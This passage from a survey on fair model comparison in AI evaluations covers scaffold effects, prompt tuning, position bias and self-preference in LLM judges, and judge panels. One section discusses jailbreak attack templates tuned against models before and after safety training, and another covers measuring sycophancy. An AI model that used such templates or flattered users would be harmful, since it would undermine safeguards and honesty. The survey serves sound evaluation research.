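The interaction can be just as large in a safety test. *Safety Under Scaffolding* measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in six models. It tested them with direct prompts and with several scaffolds, programs that manage a model's prompts and answers. One scaffold splits each question into parts, sends them to the model separately, and combines the results. Compared with direct prompting on the same questions, this scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety score by 16.8 points and raised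 Llama 4's by 18.8, shifting the difference between their scores by 35.6 points. The scaffold dropped the multiple-choice options from most of the parts, which changed the questions the models answered.

Tuning is a more ordinary way to favour one arm. Developers write templates while watching how their own model responds, and keep the wording that works. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) simulated this for embedding models, which turn text into numbers for search. One model rose from fifth place to third when it was given its best prompt and the others kept their defaults. In a subtler case, *Safety Under Scaffolding* discloses that Claude Opus 4.6 was both the main tool for building the evaluation pipeline and one of the models under test. All the models ran through the same code, and the main finding about the scaffold held without Opus, but the paper still calls for a replication with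 a pipeline built using a different model.

### Identical prompts or equal effort?

Evaluators can instead tune the prompts separately for each arm, with equal effort. Neither this design nor identical prompts is always fairer, because they measure different things. Identical prompts measure how the arms differ under one set of conditions, while separate tuning measures how they differ when evaluators have tried equally hard to get the most out of each.

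Consider an attack template, a block of text that an attacker wraps around harmful requests. The developer in the running example might have tuned such a template on the model before safety training. Suppose the true shares of harmful answers are:

| | Before training | After training | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Template tuned on the earlier model | 30% | 10% | 20 points |
| Template tuned on the trained model | 24% | 22% | 2 points |
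| Each model with its own template | 30% | 22% | 8 points |

In each of the first two rows, both arms get the same prompts, yet one row shows a large improvement and the other almost none. The relevant figure is 20 points if attackers will keep using the old template, but 8 points if they will adapt to the new model, as capable attackers do. Improving the judge would not reveal this, because all of these rates are already true rates.

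Identical prompts take little effort, are easy to reproduce, and are hard to manipulate after the fact. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (2025) describes a public collection that uses them for consistency, but acknowledges that untuned prompts may favour some models. Identical prompts suit a comparison of two versions of a product that will run behind the same system prompt, because that is how users will encounter both versions.

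Equal elicitation effort suits claims about what a model could do if misused. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's policy that elicitation resources should reflect those available to people who might misuse the model. But effort is hard to equalise, because an evaluator can fix the number of tuning rounds, the computing budget or the hours of expert time and still use a method that happens to work better on one model family. Unequal numbers of attempts would also bias the comparison. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) points out that when separate teams each use their own best setup, the result mixes the quality of the models with the quality of the teams' scaffolds.

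Tuning also has to use different prompts from the final test, or the tuned scores will be too high. Aali and colleagues kept the two sets of prompts separate when they optimised prompts, but they report each model's result under whichever of the five methods scored best on the test itself. This favours models whose scores vary more between methods, so some of the gain is luck. Measured this way, the average gain ranged from 2.3 points for o3 Mini to 12.6 for Qwen3 4B, a small open model.

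If the budget allows, an evaluator can run every arm with every template, as in the first two rows of the table above, using the same test prompts throughout. If the difference between arms is similar under each template, the choice of template hardly matters. If the order of the arms reverses between templates, *EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting the ranking as sensitive to the protocol instead of choosing one order as correct.

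## When does showing two answers in both orders remove position bias?

A judge that compares two answers has to read one first, even when both arms get the same prompts. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found position bias in every judge tested, and most favoured the first answer.

Showing the answers in both orders completely removed position bias from the 1-to-7 ratings in the earlier example, because being shown first raised either answer's rating by the same 0.3. But many judges only name a winner. An answer's chance of winning can't exceed 100%, so being shown first can't always raise that chance by the same amount.

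### Averaging log-odds and averaging win rates

The Bradley-Terry model is the standard way to analyse such verdicts. It gives each competitor a strength, and the chance of winning depends on the gap between the two strengths. Katoch, Selby and colleagues (2026), in *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation*, add a position term. Let d be the quality gap between answers A and B, and let b be the advantage of coming first. Then:

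chance that A wins when A comes first = σ(d + b)

chance that A wins when B comes first = σ(d − b)

The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns any number into a probability. The number inside the brackets is the log-odds, the logarithm of A's chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. (The full model also has a term for a judge's affinity for particular models, which swapping leaves in place.)

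Suppose d and b are both 1. The log-odds are then 2 and 0, so A wins 88% of the time when it comes first and 50% when it comes second. The average log-odds is 1, which equals the quality gap and corresponds to a true win rate of 73%. The average of the two win rates is 69%.

*DIAL* (Cai, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proves that if the position term is constant, averaging the log-odds from both orders recovers the gap between the two answers exactly. Averaging the win rates still puts the better answer above 50%, but always closer to 50% than it would be without position bias.

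Averaging win rates over both orders can greatly shrink the measured quality gap between two answers. *OSCAR* (Liu, Liu et al., 2026) defines D as the judge's chance of picking the first of two equally good answers minus its chance of picking the second. For small quality gaps, averaging multiplies the log-odds by about 1 − D². A judge that picks the first of two equal answers 90% of the time has a D of 0.8, so averaging leaves only about 36% of the gap. In real data, Llama-4-Scout's sensitivity to quality after swapping and averaging was 54% of what it was when the statistical model included a position term. Win rates from two judges with different position biases are therefore not comparable, even if the evaluator swapped the order for both.

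The guarantee about the sign holds for a single quality gap but can fail when an evaluator pools many prompts. Suppose A is better on three quarters of the prompts, with a gap of 1, and much worse on the rest, with a gap of −4. Its true win rate is 55%. With a position term of 2, averaging the win rates over both orders gives 47%, because position bias pulls the averaged win rate toward 50% more when the gap is small. A safety-trained model that is a little better on most requests and much worse on a few would fit this pattern.

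Averaging log-odds avoids the problem, but a single verdict has no usable log-odds, so the evaluator needs many repeated verdicts or the judge's own probabilities. A common shortcut is to read those probabilities from the first token (word or word fragment) that the judge would write, but this is unreliable. In *The First Token Is Not the Verdict*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) found that three Qwen3 judges did not begin with a verdict on 12% to 49% of pairs. When the researchers forced a verdict from the first token on such pairs, swapping the answers changed it 89.7% of the time, compared with 47.5% when they let the judge finish writing. The evaluator can instead fit the model above to all the verdicts at once, which Katoch and colleagues note is possible with ordinary logistic regression software.

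### When the advantage of coming first depends on the answer

So far, first place has helped both answers equally. Now let it add bA to answer A's log-odds when A comes first, and bB to answer B's when B comes first. The log-odds that A wins are d + bA in one order and d − bB in the other, so:

average log-odds = d + (bA − bB)/2

Showing the answers in both orders leaves half the difference between the two position terms. This remainder is an arm-dependent bias if one arm's answers systematically gain more from being shown first than the other arm's do.

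Suppose a judge compares a refusal from the trained model with a long, detailed answer from the earlier one. The refusal is slightly better, by 0.4 in log-odds, so its true win rate is 60%. Coming first adds 0.2 for the refusal but 1.4 for the long answer, perhaps because the detail makes any response after it look thin. The log-odds for the refusal are then 0.6 when it comes first and −1.0 when it comes second. Their average is −0.2, a win rate of 45%, so the worse response appears to win.

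The verdicts from the two orders aren't enough to calculate the error, because they give only two log-odds for three unknowns. But if the position terms vary from prompt to prompt without favouring either arm, the errors average out across prompts on the log-odds scale.

Indirect evidence suggests that order effects depend on content. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), language models decided legal disputes after reading arguments from two AI advocates. Reversing the order of the parties and their arguments changed the winner in 11% to 58% of trials, depending on the judge, more often than a consistent preference for one position could explain. *BayesJudge* (2026) estimated a position term of only −0.11 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a set of summaries. Yet among 142 order-dependent results, 38 favoured the first summary and 68 the second, with no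 clear pattern in the rest. Random inconsistency could produce some of these results, but an average position effect near zero doesn't mean that order never matters.

### Random order, both orders or ties

Evaluators handle order in three main ways. They show each pair once in a random order, average the results from both orders, or count a verdict as a tie if it changes with the order. The table applies these practices to the two examples above, with an extra row for evaluators who discard the ties.

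| | Equal position terms (gap 1) | Unequal position terms (gap 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| True win rate of A | 73% | 60% |
| A always first | 88% | 65% |
| B always first | 50% | 27% |
| Random order | 69% | 46% |
| Both orders, win rates averaged | 69% | 46% |
| Both orders, log-odds averaged | 73% | 45% |
| Both orders, ties count as half a win | 69% | 46% |
| Both orders, ties discarded | 88% | 40% |

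None of the methods for balancing the order picks the right winner in the second column.

**Random order** estimates the same quantity as averaging the win rates, as Liu and colleagues point out, with one judge call per pair instead of two. However, it doesn't show which verdicts depended on the order. If the evaluator randomises separately for each judge, a constant preference for one position cancels, whichever position the judge favours, and only the shrinkage remains. For this kind of bias, Katoch and colleagues therefore go too far when they argue that randomising can't eliminate position bias because judges favour different positions.

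Their criticism is fairer when the order is unbalanced. In the MT-Bench data, a set of comparisons between chatbots, claude-v1 appeared second far more often than first. Katoch and colleagues estimate an average position term of −0.165, which favours the second answer. Their printed 95% interval runs from −0.253 to +0.076, but the upper limit is probably missing a minus sign, since the estimate lies midway between −0.253 and −0.076. Liu and colleagues found that claude-v1 ranked first on MT-Bench when they ignored position, but modelling position put GPT-4 first, in agreement with human votes.

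Showing the two answers in both orders discards no comparisons but doubles the number of judgements. Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026), in *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, tested this on eight typed decision models, which return a probability for each allowed answer instead of writing text. Averaging the probabilities across the two orders changed accuracy by between −0.2 and +3.8 points.

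With a fixed number of judge calls, an evaluator can show n prompts in both orders or 2n prompts in one random order each. If every prompt has a gap of 1 and a position term of 1, using both orders lowers the variance by about 17%. But if half the prompts have a gap of 3 and half a gap of −3, using both orders raises it by about 73%, because extra prompts reduce the variance more than second verdicts do. Using both orders is therefore most useful when suitable prompts are scarce.

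**The tie rule** keeps a verdict if both orders agree and otherwise records a tie. Soumik (2026) tested the rule on 400 MT-Bench comparisons in *Judging the Judges*. The rule raised one judge's agreement with human labels by 4.7 points (the judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash), but the gain was no longer significant after correcting for 20 statistical comparisons. If a tie counts as half a win, the rule gives the same result as averaging the win rates from the two orders. In the first example, A wins 44% of pairs, loses 6% and ties 50%, so its win rate is 44% plus half of 50%, or 69%.

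Discarding the ties is riskier. The log-odds among the remaining verdicts are the sum of the log-odds in the two orders. A constant position term cancels in this sum, but the result is 2d, twice the true gap, which is why A appears to win 88% of the time. Reporting wins, losses and ties separately avoids this exaggeration and shows readers how many verdicts depended on order.

A verdict that stays the same when the answers are swapped can still be wrong. In *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026), four judges' unchanged verdicts matched the reference answer on only 60–69% of pairs. Where swapping changed the winner, their verdicts in the original order matched on 47–51% of pairs, a figure that has to be close to 50% because exactly one of two opposite verdicts can be right.

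Balancing the order also has limits when a judge grades a single answer by choosing from a list of scores. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared balanced and fixed list orders, using ten judgments per item for each. Balancing clearly improved agreement with human ratings in 8 of 12 tests, mainly for the judges with the strongest bias, and made no clear difference in the other four.

### Position bias and the quality gap

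The largest study devoted to position bias is by Shi, Ma and colleagues (2024), in an earlier paper also called *Judging the Judges*. They collected over 150,000 evaluations from 15 judges on 22 tasks, using answers from about 40 models, and measured three things:

- Repetition stability is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees the same prompt several times.
- Position consistency is the share of pairs for which the same answer wins in both orders.
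- Preference fairness runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to 1 for one that always picks the last, with 0 meaning no overall preference.

The capable judges generally had a repetition stability above 0.85, so chance alone can't explain their order effects. Position consistency on MT-Bench ranged from 0.57 for Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 1.0 Pro to 0.82 for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The direction of the bias also changed with the task. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a preference fairness of 0.01 on MT-Bench but 0.22 on DevBench, a set of software development tasks, where it favoured the later answer. The judges could declare a tie only on DevBench, which may explain part of the change.

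Shi and colleagues' main finding is that judges are more consistent when one answer is much better than the other. However, part of this result comes from how they measure the quality gap. They measure it by how far a model's win rate is from 50%, and they count inconsistent verdicts as ties, so low consistency makes the gap look smaller. For example, if only 60% of verdicts are consistent, the other 40% count as half a win each, and the win rate must be between 20% and 80%.

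*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) avoids this problem by taking the gaps from human ratings of school texts and essays. Six judges were tested on two collections, and in all 12 cases the judge was more consistent on pairs with larger gaps. In one collection, for example, GPT-5.4-mini was consistent on 66% of the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 96% of the quarter with the largest.

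The logistic model predicts this pattern even if the position term never changes. With a position term of 1 and independent verdicts, the judge picks the same winner in both orders 39% of the time when the answers are equally good, 50% when the gap between them is 1, and 87% when it is 3. Low consistency on close pairs is therefore not evidence of a stronger position bias. Evaluators also cannot compare judges by their consistency unless the judges saw equally difficult pairs.

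Swapping the order of the answers matters most when the two models are nearly equal, as successive versions of a model often are. Many verdicts then become ties, and the evaluator needs more prompts to find a winner.

### Position bias in recent judges

Position bias is now much weaker in the best judges. Lukassen and colleagues swapped the answers in 439 pairs and measured how many more verdicts changed than when they sent the same prompt again. The excess was at most 6 in 100 for each of five language-model judges from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5, compared with 37 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 21 for GPT-4o. All eight typed decision models were still biased, with an excess of up to 24 in 100, despite instructions to ignore the order.

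In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in March and April 2026 and found that position bias varied widely. They measured the bias as the distance between the first answer's share of wins and one half. On MT-Bench, it ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B, with GPT-5.4 at 0.083. Qwen 3 8B was also the most repeatable judge, so asking it the same question again in the same order would not have exposed its bias.

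Soumik reports a position bias of at most 0.04 in five judges and calls it negligible, but the test used pairs of identical answers, for which a judge can declare a tie. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* had already found that strongly biased judges declare ties on such pairs. Norman and colleagues tested one of Soumik's five judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on pairs of different answers and measured a bias of 0.125, which would be 0.25 on Soumik's scale if there were no ties.

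A judge with little position bias on one task may have more on another. Norman and colleagues measured a bias of only 0.041 for Claude Haiku 4.5 on MT-Bench. In *BayesJudge*, the same judge had 908 order-dependent results on summaries, of which 794 favoured the second summary and one favoured the first. The instructions may have differed as well as the task, but a published score may not apply to an evaluator who changes either. Randomising the order requires no extra judge calls, so even a low published bias score is no reason to always show one arm's answers first.

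## Does using the same judge for both arms remove the judge's bias?

Using the same judge removes only the part of its bias that affects both arms equally. A judge's severity is how strict or lenient it is towards every system. Its affinity is how much kinder it is to some systems than to others. The judge effect in the earlier breakdown of a score is the sum of the two. When one judge scores both arms, its severity drops out of the difference. Leaving out the effects of the prompt and the order of the answers:

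observed difference = true difference + (affinity for treated arm − affinity for control arm) + noise

A judge's affinity for certain models does not bias a comparison if it is equal for both arms, so a judge that overrates everything from one developer by the same amount can still compare two of that developer's models fairly. If the affinity is unequal, the bias depends on the arm and does not fully cancel.

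Katoch and colleagues need no severity term in their model of side-by-side verdicts, since a judge that only picks a winner can't be strict towards both answers, but they do need an affinity term. For GPT-4 as a judge on MT-Bench, they estimate that belonging to the same model family as the judge adds 0.411 to an answer's log-odds of winning, which would give it a 60% chance of beating an equally good answer from outside the family. They report no uncertainty interval for this estimate.

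In *CyclicJudge*, five models answered the MT-Bench questions and also scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. Two of them show both parts of the bias:

| Judge | GPT-5.2's score | Gemini 3 Flash's score | GPT-5.2's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 8.67 | 8.20 | +0.47 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.71 | 9.88 | −0.17 |
| Average of all five judges | 8.72 | 8.75 | −0.03 |

Gemini is by far the more lenient judge. If each model graded its own answers, GPT-5.2 would trail by 1.21 points, and if each graded the other's, GPT-5.2 would lead by 1.51. The gap is much smaller when the same judge grades both models, but each judge still puts its own model first: GPT-5.2 leads by 0.47 when it is the judge and trails by 0.17 when Gemini is.

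### Why the judge still has to match

Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that accepting a wrong answer accounted for 97.2% of Gemini 3.7 Flash's errors as a judge and 41.1% of GPT-5.6 Terra's, a gap of 56.1 points. Both judges made few errors, so the effect on a score is much smaller. Their error counts imply that Gemini 3.7 Flash overstated the share of correct answers by about 5.6 points and that GPT-5.6 Terra understated it by about 0.8. Two equally good models would therefore appear about 6 points apart if each were graded by a different one of these judges, which is a larger difference than many that safety evaluations report.

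Both arms also need the same judge instructions. Across the ten judges, replacing a minimal prompt with a long, detailed one cut the share of errors that were wrongful acceptances from 81.3% to 52.4%. By the same arithmetic, that change lowers the share of accepted answers by about 2 points. A developer who changes the judge or rewrites its instructions should therefore rescore the old model's stored answers instead of reusing the old scores.

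All the answers in this test came from another Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, and Vaugrante and Hagendorff suggest that Gemini 3.7 Flash's leniency may be related to self-preference. Testing this would require answers from several models, because a judge that accepts too many of one model's answers could be lenient towards all models or only towards that one.

### Measuring self-preference

Even with several models, a judge that scores its own answers highest may be right. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) compared judges on tasks with verifiable answers. Stronger models favoured their own answers more, but much of that preference was correct because their answers were better. Harmful self-preference, where a judge votes for its own wrong answer, still occurred.

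Open-ended answers have no answer key, so Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, use human scores as the measure of quality. They fit a regression, which in simplified form is:

judge's score = severity + slope × human score + self-bias (own answers only) + family bias (related models' answers only) + noise

The slope measures how closely the judge's scores follow the human ones. In the paper's simulated example, the slope is 0.8 and the self-bias is 0.25. If humans give the judge's answer and another model's answer 0.5 each, the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and the other 0.40. Without the human scores, an evaluator would see only the gap between the judge's averages, which mixes self-bias with real differences in quality. A judge whose answers are worse than its rivals' could have a strong self-bias and still show no gap.

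The slope matters because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad will seem to favor any weak model, including itself. In *CyclicJudge*, Qwen 2.5 7B gave itself 8.02 on MT-Bench, tying for first place in its own scores, although the five-judge average put it last with 7.13. Some of this apparent self-preference is probably a failure to discriminate, since Qwen gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02. Self-preference also can't explain why Llama 3.3 70B gave Qwen 8.39.

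Spiliopoulou and colleagues had nine models answer 596 prompts and then judge all the answers, while three trained annotators rated each answer on qualities such as helpfulness and completeness. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers. GPT and Claude judges also overrated answers from other models in their families, but Llama and Mistral judges did not. Llama 3 8B underrated its own answers, mostly on faithfulness to the source text. The biases were small, around 0.02 on a scale where most averages fell between 0.90 and 1.00, but strong models' scores were close enough that 0.02 could change their ranking.

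Biases this small are hard to separate from errors in the human scores. Suppose the judge's own answers are truly 0.05 better than average and the correct slope is 0.8, so their quality accounts for an extra 0.04 in the judge's score. If noise in the human ratings halves the estimated slope, the regression attributes only 0.02 to quality and the other 0.02 to self-bias. The annotators' chance-corrected agreement was low, at 0.28, although all three gave the same rating 81% of the time. Replacing the human scores with those of language models from outside the family being tested left the pattern much the same, which is reassuring.

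The method also assumes that humans and judges share any other preferences, such as one for long answers. If they don't, a preference for length may appear as self-bias in the regression, or hide a real self-bias. Adding answer length to the regression hardly changed the estimates. Separating length preference from self-bias matters for explaining the bias, but it matters less for comparing two arms, because a judge that overrates one arm for its length distorts the result just as much as one that overrates its own answers.

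### Models trained on the judge's outputs

A judge can also favour a model from another developer if that model learned from the judge's outputs. *Preference Leakage* (2025) calls such a model the judge's student and finds that judges favoured their own students. This bias was stronger for smaller students and for some types of question, and was especially hard to detect on subjective questions. The family term in Spiliopoulou and colleagues' regression would miss this bias, because it counts a student from another developer as unrelated.

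Bias from a shared judge is a particular risk when comparing a model before and after safety training. Developers often use a strong language model to write training examples, and it is convenient to use the same model as the judge. Only the later arm has then been trained on the judge's outputs. If the judge favours the style of those outputs, some of the measured improvement reflects that preference rather than safer behaviour. The comparison still looks well matched because both arms come from the same developer and model family.

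*LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) recommends reserving one model, or one family of models, for judging and not using it in any system under test. By the same reasoning, its outputs should be kept out of those systems' training data. The paper cautions that some bias may remain even then, because the training data of different models overlap.

### A baseline for self-preference

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) argue in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* that most reported self-preference has another explanation. A judge that votes for its own wrong answer may just not recognize that it is wrong. To separate the two explanations, they take questions on which the judge's answer is worse than a reference answer from another model, and record the probability that the judge votes for its own. Keeping the question and reference answer the same, they then replace the judge's answer with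 a third model's answer that also loses to the reference, and record the probability that the judge votes for the replacement.

excess self-preference = P(vote for own inferior answer) − P(vote for third model's inferior answer)

A judge that guesses on hard questions votes for its own wrong answer half the time, which earlier studies would have counted as 50% self-preference. It votes for the third model's wrong answer just as often, so its excess self-preference is zero.

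The baseline also compares two arms with the same prompts and a matched judge, and it depends on the same kind of assumption. The judge's general incompetence cancels only if the two inferior answers are equally hard to recognise as inferior. The matching guarantees only that both answers lost to the reference, so one could be nearly right and the other absurd. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only third-model answers that made the same mistake as the judge. The results were consistent with the main ones, though less precise.

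Across four earlier studies covering 37,448 evaluation pairs, the baseline accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference on average, leaving an excess of 10.4%. About half of the individual results were still statistically significant.

The abstract suggests a different reading, that nearly all of the self-preference survived, because it says the 51% of examples that stayed significant cover 89.6% of the total effect. The lay summary published with *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* gives a third reading, that true self-preference is absent from 89.6% of reported instances. The paper's detailed results support the first reading. On MMLU, a set of exam questions, Llama 3.1 8B voted for its own wrong answers 35.5% of the time, but only 0.3 percentage points more often than it voted for another model's wrong answers. For Qwen2.5 7B, the figures were 52.8% and 10.3 points.

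The 10.4% average is a poor guide to any particular judge. Llama 3.3 70B still had an excess of 23.3 points on MMLU, and Qwen2.5 72B had an excess of 19.3. On news summaries, GPT-4 was about 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for its own inferior summary than for another model's. Negative results like these lower the average excess, but the large positive ones remain. The bigger models tended to have more self-preference left. All of the judges are now old, so the figures may not apply to current ones.

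*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* reported that having judges reason at length before the verdict reduced harmful self-preference. Using the baseline, Roytburg and colleagues found that this worked in some cases, but that Qwen judges tended to become more self-preferring.

A judge's errors can distort a comparison even when they don't come from self-preference. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions correctly, and one of them is also the judge. On the 100 questions the judge got wrong, it guesses and accepts half of all answers. On the other 900, it accepts every right answer and 5% of wrong ones. Of the other model's 100 mistakes, 20 are on questions the judge also got wrong and 80 are on questions the judge got right.

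| | Judge's own model | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 900 | 900 |
| Accepted on the 100 questions where the judge guesses | 50 | 50 |
| Accepted on the other 900 questions | 900 | 824 |
| Total accepted | 950 | 874 |

The judge's own model appears to lead by 7.6 points. The judge catches 86 of the rival's 100 mistakes but only 50 of its own, because all of its own are on questions it can't judge, where it guesses. Its guesses also reject 40 of the rival's right answers. The baseline would find no excess, since the judge treats both models' wrong answers to any given question alike. The baseline is a good test of whether a judge favours its own work because it is its own, but a judge that passes still shouldn't grade a comparison that includes its own model.

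### What blinding removes

Blinding means hiding from the judge which system wrote each answer. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, tested how much the label alone matters. To get material without any model's writing style, they had ten models each choose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, repeating this 30 times. The same ten models then rated the selections from 1 to 7 on qualities such as originality and coherence.

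In the labelled experiment, the researchers told the judge that a selection was either "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", and half of these labels were false:

| | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Truly the judge's own | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Truly another model's | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label shifted the average rating by 0.43 points whether or not it was true. Six of the ten judges raised their ratings for selections labeled as their own and lowered them for selections labeled as someone else's. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised ratings for their own supposed selections, while GPT-5.5 only lowered ratings for those of others. In a follow-up with research proposals, the label raised overall ratings by about 0.2 points on a 10-point scale but lowered ratings for feasibility. Blinding prevents all of this and has no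 drawback, but an evaluation pipeline can reveal authorship by accident, such as by asking a model to grade its own earlier reply in the same conversation.

The researchers paired selections that the same judge had already given similar blind scores, so the near-identical rows of the table are not evidence that judges treat their own unlabeled work fairly. If a judge had overrated its own selections in the blind scoring, the pairing would have hidden it.

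The blind experiment is the better evidence. Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average ratings than other models' selections. After the researchers adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge, the average self-preference was 0.18 points. Two judges barely distinguished between selections, each placing at least 81% of its ratings for each quality on two neighbouring scores. Excluding them reduced the average to 0.003. But an average near zero can result from some judges favouring their own selections and others penalising theirs, and the adjusted effect varied considerably between judges. In a comparison, the evaluator therefore has to consider the affinity of the particular judge used.

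Blinding also leaves the answer itself visible. A simple classifier identified the model behind these selections 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, even though they contained no text by the models. Real answers also have a recognisable style and layout. A judge can favour an author without recognising it, because it may like answers written the way it would write them. In a safety comparison, blinding can hide a file name such as "after training", but the judge can still tell that one answer is a refusal.

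### Rotating a panel of judges

An evaluator can use several judges and hope that their affinities differ, rather than look for one neutral judge. *CyclicJudge* rotates the judges. With a panel of five, the first judge scores the first answer, the second scores the next, and the cycle restarts after the fifth. Each judge therefore scores a fifth of every model's answers, and the evaluation needs no more judge calls than it would with a single judge. The evaluator shuffles the test scenarios first so that no judge gets all the tasks of one kind.

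The argument for rotation comes from splitting up the variance of a model's score. Let n be the number of scenarios, m the number of answers per scenario, and K the number of judges drawn at random from a panel of P, each of whom scores every answer. Then:

variance = scenario variance/n + answer variance/(n × m) + residual variance/(n × m × K) + (judge variance/K) × (P − K)/(P − 1)

Adding scenarios shrinks the first three terms but not the last. The last term shrinks only when the evaluator adds judges, and it is zero when the whole panel takes part. With one judge and one answer to each of the 80 MT-Bench questions, the last term made up more than 94% of the variance for every model.

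That percentage describes the score of one model, and part of the judge variance is severity, which a matched judge would cancel anyway. For comparisons, the paper's ranking test is more informative, because a single judge there scored all five models. The table shows how often each method picked a different best model from the full panel:

| Method | 5 judge calls per scenario | 50 judge calls per scenario |
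|---|---|---|
| One judge for everything | 51% | about 50% |
| A random judge for each answer | 33% | 6.7% |
| All five judges for each answer | 27% | 2.5% |
| Rotation | 20% | 0.2% |

A tenfold increase in data made almost no difference with one matched judge. Rotating among the judges does better than using all five on each answer because the same number of calls covers five times as many answers. On MindEval, a test of mental health support, all three ways of using several judges picked the same winner as the panel every time, while a single judge did so about 80% of the time.

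These results measure agreement with the panel's own average, not accuracy. Rotating judges dilutes a bias that only one of them has. If one judge in five favours an arm by 0.5 points and the others are neutral, the result is off by 0.1, but if all five share that bias, the result is off by the full 0.5. The five judges in this study were also the five models being compared. Gemini 3 Flash leads GPT-5.2 by 0.03 points on the full panel's average, but by 0.16 when only the other three models judge. The full average includes the scores that the two models gave in their own comparison, and GPT-5.2's bias is the larger of the two.

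### Swapping the judge

Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, checked judges against human votes. Five judges from three providers decided 4,000 comparisons from Chatbot Arena, covering nine models. Each judge saw every comparison in both orders, without the models' names, and verdicts that changed with the order counted as ties. Han and Kim preregistered the hypotheses, prompts and analysis before collecting the verdicts, but they disclose that they dropped a sixth judge for logistical reasons after seeing some of the results.

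They had predicted that rankings would survive a change of judge, and they were wrong. The rank correlation with the human ranking (Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones) ranged from 0.17 to 0.89. The table covers the 23 pairs of models for which human votes showed a clear winner:

| Judge | Same winner as humans | Opposite winner | No clear winner |
|---|---|---|---|
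| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 22 | 1 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 17 | 2 | 4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 15 | 2 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 7 | 7 | 9 |
| Majority of all five | 20 | 1 | 2 |

The number of conclusions that change depends on which judges the evaluator swaps. Replacing Haiku with Flash-Lite changed none of the 23 conclusions, but replacing it with Luna reversed six and left nine without a clear winner, so about two thirds changed. Luna ran with its reasoning turned off, which may explain some of its poor performance. The two larger Claude models agreed with voters less than the small one did, perhaps because they give more weight to correctness and less to presentation, but the study didn't test this.

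Evaluators often check a result with a judge from another provider and trust it if the two agree. Han and Kim found that this helps only when one of the judges is bad. Requiring Haiku and Luna to agree removed most of Luna's errors, but left only 8 of the 23 pairs with a conclusion. Haiku and Flash-Lite agreed on every pair, including the one they both got wrong. Without human labels, an evaluator can't tell whether requiring agreement removed a bad judge's errors or kept an error that both judges share.

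The judges' majority vote was better than a typical judge but no better than the best one. Panels work best when their members' mistakes are independent, and these judges' mistakes didn't seem to be. Among comparisons where Haiku, Luna and Flash-Lite each picked a winner, all three disagreed with the human vote 15.8% of the time. If their disagreements had been independent, this would have happened 3.5% of the time. Careless human votes must explain some of the overlap, since each comparison had only one vote and a careless vote makes every good judge appear wrong.

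The study also measured affinity directly. The next table shows how much higher each judge scored a provider's models than human voters did, counting a win as 1 and a tie as 0.5. The last row is the plain average of the five judges.

| Judge | Anthropic | Google | OpenAI | Mistral | Alibaba |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | +0.10 | +0.08 | −0.02 | −0.16 | −0.19 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | +0.07 | +0.09 | 0.00 | −0.15 | −0.17 |
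| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.10 | +0.13 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.03 |
| GPT-6 Luna | +0.25 | −0.11 | −0.07 | −0.13 | −0.15 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | −0.11 | +0.16 | +0.13 | −0.11 | −0.06 |
| Average | +0.04 | +0.07 | +0.03 | −0.12 | −0.12 |

Blinding did not prevent these biases, and not all of them were self-preference. Opus, Sonnet and Flash-Lite favoured their own providers' models, but Haiku marked Anthropic's models down, and an OpenAI judge showed the strongest affinity in the table, for Anthropic's models. An evaluator who only avoided judges from the same family as one of the arms would have missed that affinity.

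Averaging the judges brings the affinity for Anthropic's models close to zero, because the judges disagree about them. Averaging doesn't remove the gap for Mistral's and Alibaba's models, which all five judges scored lower than the voters did. The voters may be wrong, since they express preferences and don't check facts. But if the judges are wrong, their agreement would make the result look more trustworthy than it is. Han and Kim suggest using a small set of human labels to find which judge suits the task. For a comparison, that set needs answers from both arms, because a judge can be accurate on one but not the other.

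## What do reward-model studies show about biases that cancel?

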